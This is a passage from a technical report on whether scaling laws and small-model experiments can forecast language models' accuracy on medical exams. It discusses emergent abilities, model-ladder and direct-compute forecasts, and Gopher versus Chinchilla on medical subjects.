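A scaling law also predicts the average loss on general text, most of which has little to do with medicine. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, for example, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) took 80.2% of their English training text from a web scrape and only 1.6% from papers. Even in a medical paper, most tokens are ordinary words that a model can predict without medical knowledge. Only a few, such as "bradykinin" in a sentence about the side effects of lisinopril, depend on a medical fact.

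Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 100,000 depends on the kind of rare fact that a medical exam tests, and that learning all of these facts cuts a model's loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. Its average loss then falls by 4 / 100,000, or 0.00004. The predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla was 0.03 to 0.06, roughly a thousand times larger. Learning these facts could raise an exam score by tens of points without visibly changing the average loss. A model could also predict web pages and computer code better, lowering its average loss by 0.04, without learning any of these facts.

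Du and colleagues did not measure the loss on medical facts separately, so this dilution argument rests on arithmetic. Their experiments suggest that dilution weakens the link between loss and accuracy less than the arithmetic implies. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same average loss had about the same scores on 12 tests, whatever their size. On TriviaQA, which tests factual recall without a supplied text, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996. Each fact contributes almost nothing to the average loss, but a model seems to learn many facts as its predictions improve generally.

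That relationship depends on the models being trained on the same text. Du and colleagues warn that the losses of models trained on different collections are not directly comparable. Two models could therefore have equal losses but score very differently on a medical exam if one was trained on more medical text.

Even on ordinary text, some parts of the loss may follow scaling laws better than others. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, divided the loss according to the rank of the correct token, which they define as the number of tokens that the model rates as more probable. They rewrote the loss as

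loss = −Σ p_e log p_e + Σ p_e log(p_e / q_e) − log K

where p_e is the fraction of positions at which the correct token has rank e. To find q_e, they take the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to correct tokens of rank e, and divide it by K, the sum of these means over all ranks. The part −Σ p_e log p_e, which they call error-entropy, depends only on ranks. It approaches zero as the model puts the correct token at the top almost every time. The rest of the loss depends on how large the probabilities are.

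Yan and colleagues studied 32 models from the Qwen, Pythia and GPT-2 families and found that error-entropy was the only part of the loss that consistently followed a power law. It made up nearly 90% of the loss in small models and a declining share in larger ones. These results don't show that error-entropy predicts exam accuracy better than the whole loss does, because the law was fitted to Wikipedia, web pages and code. Like error-entropy, an exam mark depends on how the correct answer ranks rather than on the exact size of the probabilities, but error-entropy uses the correct token's rank in the entire vocabulary, not its rank against three plausible wrong answers. Error-entropy also fitted a power law only slightly better than the loss did, with an R² of 0.90 compared with 0.87 on web text when all three families were combined. Both fits assumed a power law without a floor, and adding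 a floor is another way to explain why the loss falls more slowly in large models.

### Are sudden jumps real?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether large models gain some abilities suddenly, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The answer matters for any medical test on which small models score at chance, because an analyst can't predict when accuracy will rise by extrapolating from flat scores.

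*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One of its examples is MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla trained with about 10^22 FLOPs or less did no better than guessing on average across the subjects, while versions trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOPs did much better. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would have predicted no improvement.

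If a medical test behaves like this, chance-level scores can't be used to predict when accuracy will start to improve, but they don't prove that it never will. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla failed to beat chance even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be responsible. PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs, later beat chance without a major change of design. The scale needed to beat chance also varies between models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance while the much larger GPT-3 did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

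Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. They assumed that the loss per token falls as a power law in model size N, which makes the probability of a correct token

p = exp(−(N / c)^α)

with a constant c and a negative exponent α. If an answer has k tokens and earns a mark only when all of them are correct, accuracy is roughly p^k. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy on a five-token answer goes from 3% to 17% to 59%.

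"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests whether sudden jumps in performance as models get larger result from how answers are scored. GPT-3's performance on arithmetic problems jumped when answers had to match exactly, but improved gradually when the score counted the wrong tokens in each answer. With exact-match scoring on more problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple choice.

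Something similar to the multiplication in p^k can happen when an exam question requires several facts, although the formula does not apply directly to a one-letter answer. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each of two unrelated facts right, it has a 25% chance of getting both right. The paper discusses a related hypothesis from Michaud and colleagues that models learn many separate skills and that a larger model is more likely to have all the skills a task requires.

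On this view, a medical score at chance may only mean that the test is too small or the marking too coarse. In the invented S-shaped curve above, a model trained with 10^20 FLOPs has a true accuracy of 26.6%. The standard error on the 1,273 questions of MedQA-USMLE is about 1.2 percentage points, so the score would look like guessing. Distinguishing that accuracy from guessing with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 questions.

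Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also recommended scores that use the model's probabilities. For multiple-choice questions they used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the ideal probability (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest). A lower score is better. Apparent jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under this score.

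Later work weakens the case for this remedy. Du and colleagues compare a model that puts all its probability on A for every question with one that gives each of four options 0.25. Their average Brier scores are 1.5 and 0.75, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. The 2025 study by Schaeffer, Miranda, Koyejo and other researchers found that correlation with compute is lost when the wrong options enter the calculation, and that the Brier score does not restore it. The 2023 paper does not rule out real jumps. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also could not rescore Gopher's or Chinchilla's answers on MMLU, because they had no access to either model.

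Du and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU began to rise only after pre-training loss had fallen to about 2.2. Models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters all stayed near 25% until then, and afterwards climbed along the same curve. A Chinese exam and two sets of mathematics problems had turning points at about the same loss. The turning point on MMLU remained when the group measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy, and the Brier score did not improve on 0.75 until the same loss. On the other eight tests, scores improved from the start. One of these was RACE, a reading test with a multiple-choice format much like MMLU's. The group suspects that MMLU behaves differently because its questions are harder.

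If a medical test has such a threshold, an analyst could use a scaling law to estimate when a larger model will reach it. But the analyst must first know where the threshold is, which can't be worked out from chance-level scores. Du's group also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them scored close to chance on MMLU. The value of 2.2 can't be applied to other models either, because it depends on the training text and the vocabulary.

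The two sides disagree less about multiple-choice tests than the titles of their papers suggest. Wei's group had already noticed that the loss on the answers can improve while accuracy is still at chance. In three multiple-choice tasks, the log-probabilities of the correct and wrong options changed together at smaller scales, then separated at the scale where accuracy rose. The same thing happens with bradykinin and histamine in the invented example. An exam score depends on the model telling the correct answer from the others, and the probability of the correct answer can improve smoothly for a long time before the model can do this reliably.

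Some jumps may also depend on luck in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took two small Qwen models, replaced part of each with random values and retrained them on mixtures of news and MMLU practice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, using different random values each time. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because those models had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around chance or better. The smaller models still formed two groups when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so the accuracy metric alone did not create the split.

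Retraining part of a finished model is only a substitute for training many models from scratch, and the retrained models did not recover all their earlier knowledge. But *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports sudden, random gains in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, based on ten training runs at each size. If medical scores behave the same way, a single small model is a poor basis for a forecast, because another run at the same size might score very differently. Zhao and colleagues recommend predicting both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run.

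## How well do small models predict a larger model's accuracy?

Before training a large model, a developer can train several small ones on the same mixture of text, with the same design and settings, and extend the trend in their test scores to predict the large model's accuracy. Accuracy is easiest to forecast under these conditions because only scale differs between the small models and the large one.

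Researchers use small models to predict a larger model's accuracy in two ways. In two-stage prediction, they forecast the larger model's loss from its scale, then convert that loss into accuracy. In direct prediction, they fit a curve relating training compute directly to accuracy. Both methods have come within about two points of the true score on some tests and missed by five or more on others.

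### Two-stage prediction with a ladder of small models

Meta's researchers forecast Llama 3's score on the ARC-Challenge science test in two stages. They related training compute to the loss on the correct answers, then used an S-shaped curve to turn that loss into accuracy. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied a less compute-intensive version of this method to eight tests.

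"Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders" used a "ladder" of 16 small models to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. The ladder covered every combination of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and four training lengths of 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, slightly less than 1% of the compute for the two large models together. The largest ladder run used about 2 × 10^21 FLOPs. The smaller target model used about 80 times that much compute, and the larger one about 200 times.

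To forecast the loss, the group used Hoffmann's formula for L(N, D), but with L as the task loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. Each test has its own constants. The group then converted task loss into accuracy with the curve

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L0)))

where a and b set the curve's top and bottom, k its steepness and L0 its midpoint. Sixteen finished models would give only 16 points for this curve, so the group added copies of the models saved partway through training, which brought the total to about 1,400.

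For MMLU, the fitted formulas are

L = 38.07 / N^0.23 + 100.09 / D^0.24 + 0.45

accuracy = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the size term is 0.21 and the data term is 0.09, so the predicted loss is 0.75 and the predicted accuracy is 51.5%. The same formulas predict 39% for the largest ladder model. The 7-billion-parameter model scored about 49%, and the group's own forecast was off by only 0.6 points. Rounding in the printed constants can explain why the 51.5% calculated here is less accurate, since rounding the exponent 0.23 alone can shift the predicted accuracy by two points.

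The table shows how far the forecasts missed on each test, in percentage points.

| Test | Subject | Questions | 7-billion model | 13-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 exam subjects | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | How an everyday scene continues | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
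| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was 1.1 points on MMLU, PIQA, Social IQa and HellaSwag, and 6.9 points on the remaining four tests. The subject of a test doesn't explain the difference, because MMLU, in the first set, and ARC, in the second, both consist of exam questions. The group had left out two other common tests, BoolQ and Winogrande, because their losses and scores were noisier.

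Bhagia and colleagues measured the error of each stage separately. For the smaller target model on ARC-Challenge, the first stage's predicted loss was off by 7.0%, and the second stage's predicted accuracy was off by 7.6% when given the true loss. With both stages together, the error was 16.9% of the true accuracy. On PIQA, the separate errors were 2.0% and 2.3%, but the combined error was only 1.0% because the two partly cancelled. An accurate final forecast therefore doesn't prove that both stages are accurate.

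Before anyone trains the large model, forecasters can identify some tests that are likely to be hard to predict. The group measured how much the loss on each test varied across the last ten saved copies of its largest ladder model. Tests with more variation tended to have larger errors in the conversion from loss to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.82 across ten tests.

The number of questions in a benchmark also affects how closely its score can be predicted. OpenBookQA and PubMedQA have only 500 each, so the standard error of a score near 50% is 2.2 points. But sampling error can't explain prediction errors of ten points on ARC-Challenge, where the standard error is at most 1.5 points.

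### Which loss should the forecast use?

The task loss measures only the correct answer, but the wrong options also affect which answer a model picks. Bhagia's group therefore tried a loss that compares the correct answer with the others. Accuracy predictions based on the true value of this loss were slightly better on average. But the complete forecast for MMLU was much worse, missing by 9.0 points for the smaller target model and 10.4 for the larger.

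The reason is that the new loss varies very little, so although it tracks accuracy closely, it is of little use unless it can be forecast precisely. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and a loss of 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%. For the larger target, a 0.6% error in the predicted loss became a 2.9% error in the predicted accuracy.

The group also tried predicting accuracy from ordinary loss on web text, the measure closest to what Kaplan and Hoffmann predicted. The average error across the eight tests was surprisingly low, at about 2 points for the smaller target model and 3 for the larger, compared with about 4 for both with task loss. Errors fell on ARC-Challenge from more than 10 points to 0.9 and 2.5, but rose on MMLU to 1.1 and 2.6.

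Bhagia and colleagues recommend a task-specific loss for new tests, because loss on web text may not predict accuracy in other fields. This concern applies to medicine, where a small part of the training text may supply most of the relevant facts.

The question format is a further difficulty. The group got these results by scoring each option as a written-out answer and counting the one with the lowest loss as the model's choice. In medical exams, the model usually sees all the options and answers with a letter, and small models score at chance in that format. During training, the large OLMo models' scores in the letter format also stayed at chance at first, then rose sharply, then improved steadily.

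The ladder models couldn't show when this rise would come or what would follow it. To forecast MMLU scores in the letter format, the group had to use saved copies of the large models, taken up to halfway through training for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to a quarter of the way through for the 13-billion one. The final errors were 0.3 and 0.4 points, but the developer had already paid for much of the training by then.

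The same ladder also worked to some extent for a larger model, with 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens. The ladder used 0.45% as much compute as that model. Prediction errors stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa but were again larger on the two ARC tests.

### Averages are easier than single tests

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, predicted the average over 17 tests. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. They related the average error rate, which is the share of questions a model gets wrong, to the loss on held-out web text:

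error rate = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are constants. As the loss L falls, the exponential term grows and the error rate drops. The formula can be combined with a scaling law for the loss to predict the error rate from a model's size and training data.

The group forecast the average error rate of its 6.9-billion-parameter models from smaller runs that together used about a twentieth of the compute. The forecasts were off by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the true value, depending on the training text. Forecasts for single tests were far worse, off by 26% to 82% on HellaSwag and by 5% to 29% on ARC-Easy. If a model gets 30% of the questions wrong, an 80% miss means a forecast of 54% or 6%.

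Averaging scores across tests helps because their irregularities partly cancel. If the scores on 17 tests each had independent errors of 8 points, the average would have an error of only about 2. The average is useful to a developer who wants a generally better model, but a hospital can't rely on it to predict how a model will do on one exam.

The 0.05% error was probably partly luck, too. When Gadre's group left out the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the largest it had used for fitting, the error rose to 10.64%. Forecasting accuracy also took more compute than forecasting loss. The loss law predicted the largest model's loss to within 0.7%, using runs that totalled 2.4 × 10^19 FLOPs. The runs for the accuracy forecast used 11 times as much compute.

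### Direct prediction from compute

A direct forecast avoids the question of which loss to use. OpenAI's researchers had already made one for GPT-4, whose success rate on programming problems they predicted from models with a thousandth of its compute. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple tried to do the same for a wider range of tests. Their law is

−log Q = A / C^α

where C is training compute and A and α are constants for each test. On multiple-choice tests, Q is the chance-corrected accuracy. With unlimited compute, the right side goes to zero and Q goes to 1.

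Suppose two models trained with 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs score 40% and 50% on a four-option test. Their chance-corrected accuracies are 0.20 and 0.33, and the negative logarithms of these are 1.61 and 1.10. Ten times the compute has therefore multiplied the negative logarithm by 0.68. Under the law, the next tenfold increase will multiply it by 0.68 again, to 0.75. That corresponds to a chance-corrected accuracy of 0.47 and a score of 60%. At 10^23 FLOPs, the predicted score is 70%.

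This law makes an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. The curve is steepest where Q is 1/e, or about 0.37, which corresponds to 53% accuracy on a four-option test. It has only two constants, so it can't fit every shape, but small irregularities in the data are less likely to distort it.

The researchers used 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. Three-quarters of the training text came from the web, and the rest was code and mathematics. To test the law, they fitted it to runs that used between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, all with 20 tokens per parameter, then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. They left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because those scores were too noisy.

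Over 12 tests, the error averaged 2.0 points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (mathematics word problems). A more flexible formula with a bend in it had an average error of 2.5 points, although it did better on half of the tests.

Krajewski's group also allowed the ratio of tokens to parameters to vary:

−log Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

The law is Hoffmann's formula without the constant term that sets a floor on loss. Its average error was 1.8 points on a held-out set that included every run with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the study. The law can therefore work at more than one ratio of data to model size.

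Both formulas assume that a sufficiently large model would answer every question correctly. Many tests contain faulty questions that make this impossible, so the group also offers a version with a lower maximum accuracy. The choice of version matters little when scores are around 50%, but much more when they approach the maximum.

### Is the direct method better?

Krajewski and colleagues used their own runs to compare two ways of predicting larger models' accuracy. One predicts accuracy directly, and the other predicts loss first and then converts it into accuracy. The direct method missed by 1.5 points on average, while the two-stage method missed by 4.4 points with a straight line and 4.7 with an S-shaped curve. The group thinks the two-stage method did worse because a small error in the predicted loss grows when the second formula converts it into accuracy.

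Bhagia's results on ARC-Challenge show that this can happen. Krajewski's comparison is weaker evidence for the explanation. Krajewski's group writes that two-stage methods often fit the smaller models better but still predict the larger ones worse, which would point to compounding. But on average the direct law also fitted the smaller models better, with an R² of 0.986 against 0.974 and 0.943 for the two-stage methods. The two-stage methods may therefore have predicted worse simply because their curves described these data less well.

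Bhagia's group reached the opposite conclusion when it tried to predict accuracy directly, in one stage. Its errors averaged more than 30 points, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted formula did not depend on model size. But that formula had seven constants, and the group could fit it only to the 16 finished models. Krajewski's formula has two constants for each test and was fitted to many more finished runs. Bhagia's result therefore shows the danger of fitting a complicated formula to few models, but it is weak evidence against direct prediction with a simple one.

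The forecasts also cover different gaps in compute. Krajewski's targets had at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest runs used for fitting, while Bhagia's had 80 and 200 times. Despite the much larger gap, Bhagia's two-stage forecasts had an average error of about 4 points, similar to the two-stage errors in Krajewski's comparison. The tests differ, but this suggests that Krajewski's group did not compare its law with the strongest two-stage method. Neither study shows how accurate the two-constant law would be over a 100-fold gap.

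Krajewski's group also found that several intermediate measures, including the loss on web text, the log-probability of the answer and the Brier score, tracked accuracy about equally well, usually with an R² above 0.95, and concluded that the choice between them hardly matters. Bhagia's MMLU forecasts contradict this, since switching to a different loss raised the error from 0.6 to 9.0 points. A close fit among existing models doesn't guarantee a good forecast for a larger one.

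### Predictable scaling in 18 of 46 tasks

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports the most pessimistic result. It uses the results that Gadre's group had published for 46 tasks, including the 17 in that group's average. For each task, Lourie's group plotted the score against the loss and checked whether transforming the loss gave a straight line, which a forecaster could extend.

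Scores followed a straight-line trend as the loss improved on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%). The other 28 were of five kinds: scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, were too noisy, showed no trend, or rose suddenly in a way that an S-shaped curve described better than a straight line.

Which training collection appeared better also depended on the text used to measure loss. To compare models trained on different collections, researchers need to measure their loss on the same text. Lourie and colleagues did this with C4 (a collection of English web pages) and with a collection of code in 100 programming languages. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, models trained on the RedPajama collection scored higher than models trained on C4 at equal loss on web pages, but lower at equal loss on code.

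A likely reason is that models trained on C4 have seen little code, so they must be more capable in general to predict it as well as models trained on a more varied collection. The same could happen with medical text. A model trained on many medical papers might answer medical questions unusually well for its loss on web pages, but unusually badly for its loss on medical papers.

This reversal means that a curve relating loss to accuracy is specific to the training recipe that produced it. It doesn't undermine a forecast for one fixed recipe, because that forecast doesn't involve comparing training texts.

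The same test can show different scaling trends in different studies. Lourie's group compared Gadre's results with those of Magnusson and colleagues on ten shared tests and found clear differences on three. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's. Gadre's version had fewer answer options, and the two studies also used different models and prompts. BoolQ showed no trend in Magnusson's data, apparently because the losses covered too narrow a range. Lourie's group set Social IQa aside because the software Gadre's group used had contained wrong answers for it.

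### Do the two results conflict?

The groups counted different things and used different models, which explains much of the apparent conflict between Krajewski's average error of 2 points and a success rate of 39%.

Krajewski's group chose 12 popular tests and ignored scores close to chance. Small models hardly beat guessing on many of the 46 tasks. Gadre's group had picked its 17 tests because at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance on each. That filter doesn't guarantee a clean trend, since CommonsenseQA passed it and accuracy on it still rose and fell. But accuracy is even harder to forecast on a task that no small model can do.

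The models also differ greatly in scale. Of Gadre's 104 models, 95 had 411 million parameters or fewer, and nearly half used less than 3 × 10^18 FLOPs, the minimum in Krajewski's fits. Accuracy on a test could look flat or noisy in Gadre's range but follow a smooth curve in Krajewski's. Krajewski and colleagues warn that forecasts are reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from test to test.

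The studies also define success differently. Lourie's group counted S-shaped curves as irregular, because a forecaster can't easily extend them from their flat part. Krajewski's law and Bhagia's accuracy curve are both S-shaped, so some tasks that Lourie's group rejected might suit these methods. Lourie's group judged the shape of each trend, while Krajewski's group measured the prediction error for larger models. That error can be small even on a test with a messy trend, if the test's scores barely change.

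The fixed ratio of tokens to parameters seems to matter less. Gadre's models had 5 to 640 tokens per parameter, and those with 5 did not follow the trend. At higher ratios the loss still followed a regular law, and Krajewski's extended formula still worked when the ratio varied.

The two findings are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues show that accuracy on many common tests is predictable over a moderate increase in scale once models score well above chance, but Lourie and colleagues show that this can't be assumed for a new test. Fitting Krajewski's law to all 46 tasks and measuring its errors on the largest models would be a more direct check, but neither group did this.

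### Learning from earlier training runs

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network, with 19.5 million parameters, to recognise how accuracy tends to develop, instead of choosing a formula. They trained it on 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 published training runs, each tested on 66 tasks.

The network uses a model's scores from the first 20% of its training to predict its scores for the rest of the run. It also uses the probabilities that the model gives to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text, without averaging them into a single loss. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve fitted separately to each task.

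The comparison favours each method in one respect. The researchers gave the S-shaped curve the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict. They gave the network, but not the curve, the early scores from the run being forecast. A version of the network without any token probabilities still achieved about 90% of the improvement, so those early scores account for much of the network's advantage.

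The method needs scores from the first fifth of the large model's training, so a developer can't use it to predict that model's accuracy from small models alone. It is better suited to deciding whether to continue a run. Given the first 20% of two runs, the network correctly predicted which would have the better final score 76.6% of the time, against 63.7% for the S-shaped curve.

The network also estimates its uncertainty by giving a range that should contain the true score 80% of the time, and in tests the range did so 77.6% of the time. Most of the formulas in these studies give no such estimate. The network also worked on model families that were absent from its training data, including models with up to 12 billion parameters, although the largest model it had learned from had 1 billion. Its error on 13 tasks left out of its training was no higher than on the others.

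An average error of 2 points is less impressive on tests where scores hardly vary. On MMLU, the error was 2.0 points for the network, 3.6 for the S-shaped curve, and only 3.9 for always guessing the average score from earlier runs. The network improved on that simple guess much more on HellaSwag, with an error of 0.5 points against 6.6.

### The medical questions in these studies

None of these errors was measured on a medical test alone. Krajewski's 12 tests cover science, common sense, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The closest to a medical exam may be the factual recall test TriviaQA, where the law's prediction was off by 2.6 points. But TriviaQA tests general knowledge, which appears on web pages far more often than the side effects of uncommon drugs.

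Krajewski's group also trained models only on C4. These models followed the law on several general tests but scored at chance on programming and mathematics. More compute, at least up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, did not make up for the lack of relevant training text. Forecasts of accuracy on medical questions would face the same problem if the training mixture contained little medicine.

MMLU includes medical questions, but Bhagia's and Hu's groups report one score for all its subjects. The six medical subjects make up 1,089 of the 14,042 questions, or about 8%. If every question counts equally, an 8-point error on the medical ones would change the total by only 0.6 points, which is the size of Bhagia's error for the smaller target. The MMLU forecast could therefore be accurate even if a medical forecast were poor. Krajewski's group found that some MMLU subjects track the total much better than others,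 so the total isn't a safe substitute for a medical score.

PubMedQA is among Gadre's 17 tests and the 46 that Lourie's group examined. Neither Gadre's average nor the overall count of 18 predictable tasks shows how well the formula predicts PubMedQA alone. PubMedQA also has an unusual weakness as a test of small models. Because "yes" is the most common answer, a small model could beat chance by a wide margin just by choosing it often. A trend in the model's score might therefore reflect how often it answers "yes" rather than how well it understands the abstracts.

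## Is the compute split that minimises loss also best for medical questions?

Hoffmann's group chose Chinchilla's size and training length to minimise loss on general text. A developer interested mainly in medicine might do better with a different split of the same compute. A larger model can store more facts, but the same compute can train a smaller model on more text containing those facts.

### Gopher and Chinchilla on medicine

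Gopher and Chinchilla used about the same training compute, and Hoffmann and colleagues report both models' results on medical text and medical questions in an appendix. They give the loss in bits per byte, which is a text's total loss divided by its length in bytes instead of tokens, so that models with different vocabularies can be compared.

| Medical text | Gopher | Chinchilla | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
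| PubMed abstracts | 0.578 | 0.559 | 3.3% |
| PubMed Central (full papers) | 0.525 | 0.504 | 4.0% |
| NIH ExPorter (grant summaries) | 0.590 | 0.572 | 3.1% |

The next table shows accuracy on the six medical subjects of MMLU. The last column is the 95% margin of error on the gain, calculated as if the two models had answered separate sets of questions.

| Subject | Questions | Gopher (%) | Chinchilla (%) | Gain (points) | Margin |
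|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional medicine | 272 | 64.0 | 75.4 | 11.4 | ±7.7 |
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | 67.2 | 75.1 | 7.9 | ±7.7 |
| College medicine | 173 | 60.1 | 66.5 | 6.4 | ±10.1 |
| College biology | 144 | 70.8 | 79.9 | 9.1 | ±9.9 |
| Anatomy | 135 | 56.3 | 70.4 | 14.1 | ±11.4 |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 69.0 | 69.0 | 0.0 | ±12.8 |
| All six | 1,089 | 64.6 | 73.3 | 8.7 | ±3.9 |

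Chinchilla is clearly better on the six subjects combined. Among individual subjects, the evidence is strongest for professional medicine, followed by anatomy. The gain in clinical knowledge barely exceeds its margin of error. This is weak evidence because, with six subjects, there would be about a one in four chance of at least one difference exceeding its margin even if the models were equally good. The gains in college medicine and college biology could be noise.

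The tie in medical genetics is weak evidence that the models are equally accurate there, because a real gain of ten points could easily be lost to sampling error on a test of 100 questions. The gains across subjects range from 0 to 14 points, which is about the spread that sampling error would produce if Chinchilla's true advantage were 9 points in every subject. The margins of error are probably too wide, since both models answered the same questions.

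Two models are too few to show how accuracy changes with loss, and these two also differ in their optimiser, vocabulary and training mixture. We therefore can't conclude that a 3% or 4% lower loss on medical text raises accuracy by 9 points. The change of vocabulary may matter especially for some medical questions, because Hoffmann's group found that it helped the model to represent chemistry.

Even a perfectly controlled comparison of two models would show only that one compute split is better than the other, not that it is the best. Hoffmann's group could have used the same compute to train a model with 120 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens. Chinchilla's 9-point lead over Gopher doesn't rule out that this model would have answered medical questions better than Chinchilla.

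### Do knowledge questions favour size or data?

Finding the best split for one kind of question requires training models of many sizes at each compute budget. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. They measured the loss on the correct answers to knowledge questions and coding problems, then compared the best model size for each test with the size that Llama 3's scaling law recommends for general text.

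On every knowledge test, the best model was larger than the scaling law's optimum and was trained on less text. The opposite was true on every coding test. The difference for knowledge tests was greatest at small compute budgets.

The training mixture could have caused this, because about 58% of it was rich in factual knowledge and only 20% contained code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied both shares at the smallest compute budget. For either skill, the optimal model grew larger as the share of relevant text increased. At equal shares, however, the optimal model was still larger for knowledge questions than for coding problems. The researchers suspect that knowledge is harder to compress. That seems plausible for medicine, because knowing one drug's side effects often does little to help predict another's, whereas a syntax rule in a programming language applies to millions of lines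 of code.

The evidence on medical questions is more limited. One of the knowledge tests combined 22 MMLU subjects, including clinical knowledge, professional medicine and medical genetics. The group excluded anatomy, college medicine and college biology because they required reasoning or did not clearly test knowledge. The MMLU test was also the only held-out knowledge test that did not follow the usual pattern when the share of knowledge-rich text changed. The group attributes this to noise from averaging over many subjects.

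A question that describes a patient may also need both factual recall and reasoning. If code is a fair stand-in for reasoning, as the group assumes, the reasoning in a MedQA question favours more data, while the recall favours more parameters. The group measured loss on the correct answer, so its results don't show which split gives the highest accuracy, which also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options.

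The general-purpose split is probably only slightly worse for medical questions. Changing the text used to measure loss shifted the best model size by more than 30% at the smallest compute budget, but by a little over 10% at the three largest. Errors of this size hardly affect the average loss. According to Hoffmann's formula, giving Chinchilla 50% more parameters and a third less text would raise its loss by less than 0.01. The effect on rare medical facts could be larger, because they contribute so little to that average.

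### How many facts can a model store?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of factual knowledge a model can store per parameter. They trained models on invented biographies with random birth dates, universities and employers, so a model could answer correctly only if it had stored the facts. Recording which of 300 equally likely universities a person attended takes log2(300), or about 8.2 bits.

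Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, across a wide range of sizes and designs. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

On this estimate, medicine needs very little room. A million medical facts of 10 bits each would fill 5 million parameters. Large models that get medical questions wrong must have some other difficulty, and the same experiments suggest one. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were "junk", text without useful knowledge, models that met each useful fact 100 times stored 20 times less of it. More exposures made up most of the loss:

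| Training text | Bits per parameter, 100 exposures | Bits per parameter, 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Useful facts only | 1 | 2 |
| One-eighth useful, seven-eighths junk | 0.05 | 0.8 |

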